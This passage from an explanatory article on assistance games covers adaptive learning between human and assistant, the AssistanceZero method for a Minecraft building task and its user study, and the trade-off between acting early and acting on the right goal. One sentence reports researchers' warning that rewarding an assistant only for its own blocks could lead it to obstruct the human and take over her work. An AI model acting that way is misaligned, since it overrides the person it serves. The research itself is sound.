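- *The goals can't react to play.* With three goals and two signals, the best fixed pair can ignore the rarest goal and still succeed at least two thirds of the time. But an adversary who sees past play can always choose a goal that the players will get right at most half the time. They then lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average, forever. A goal that shifts because of the assistant's help isn't usually so hostile, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.
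- *The assistant has no private information.* The reasons for hiding or revealing what it knows therefore don't arise.
- *Every round ends after one action each.* The results don't cover a long task with a single goal.

The algorithm also requires the human to remember every past goal and run an optimisation over menus, which no ordinary user will do. The more practical lesson is that the two players can learn differently. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that earlier work also reached Stackelberg outcomes by making one player's learning more stable than the other's.

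### A fixed human model in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, AssistanceZero, takes the division of labour to its extreme by keeping a model of the human fixed while the assistant adapts to it.

The game takes place on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The goal θ is a blueprint of a house. Placing or breaking a block earns both players 1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes the building further away. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps. Both players choose their actions at the same time in every step. The assistant can use the whole history of states and actions, but it never sees the blueprint.

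Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but the resulting assistant built almost none of the house. Early in training its blocks were usually wrong, and the shared reward also varied with the human's actions, so the clearest lesson it could learn was to build nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little. But that reward is no longer shared, and the researchers warn that it could lead an assistant to block the human and act in their place.

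AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible moves. This kind of search relies on the outcome and value of each move, which here depend on things the assistant can't see. A neural network therefore predicts which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs in each position, and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate the rest of the game.

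Because the assistant and the human act simultaneously, the assistant chooses its block before it sees the human's action in that step, so it can value the block using its belief from before her action. Laidlaw and colleagues value the human's block using the belief after her action, because what she builds is evidence about the blueprint.

With the simulated human used to develop the method, the assistant built 27% of the house, while the best version of PPO built 7%. In a smaller test, a version whose network couldn't remember earlier steps contributed nothing useful. The simulated human that combined imitation with planning needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

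Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human who couldn't see the blueprint either. They didn't know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections.

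This is good evidence that an assistant can adapt to a person within a single task. It is weak evidence about who leads over months of use, because each participant built only one house with each assistant. The roles might also reverse in deployment, because an assistant's weights may stay fixed between updates while its users change their habits in days. The assistant would then be the slow player, and the users would adapt to it.

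### Adapting too early

A fast follower can also respond to the wrong thing. *MindZero* (2026) tests helpers in a grid world where a human wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours. The helper has to come up with its own guesses about the goal and revise them at every step. A helper that decides late has little left to help with, but one that decides early may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course, which can set it back badly.

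In the Minecraft game, a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a block that is right with probability p is worth p − (1 − p) on average. Placing it is worthwhile when p is above ½. If a wrong block lost 4 points, the assistant would have to be more than 80% sure. In games that meet Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's conditions, the human can avoid this trade-off between acting early and being sure by revealing her goal with her first action.

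Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train language models in the same way, with messages as the actions and another model playing the human. The two would take turns instead of acting simultaneously, so the assistant would see each message before choosing its reply. The assistant could also ask a question when p is too low to act.
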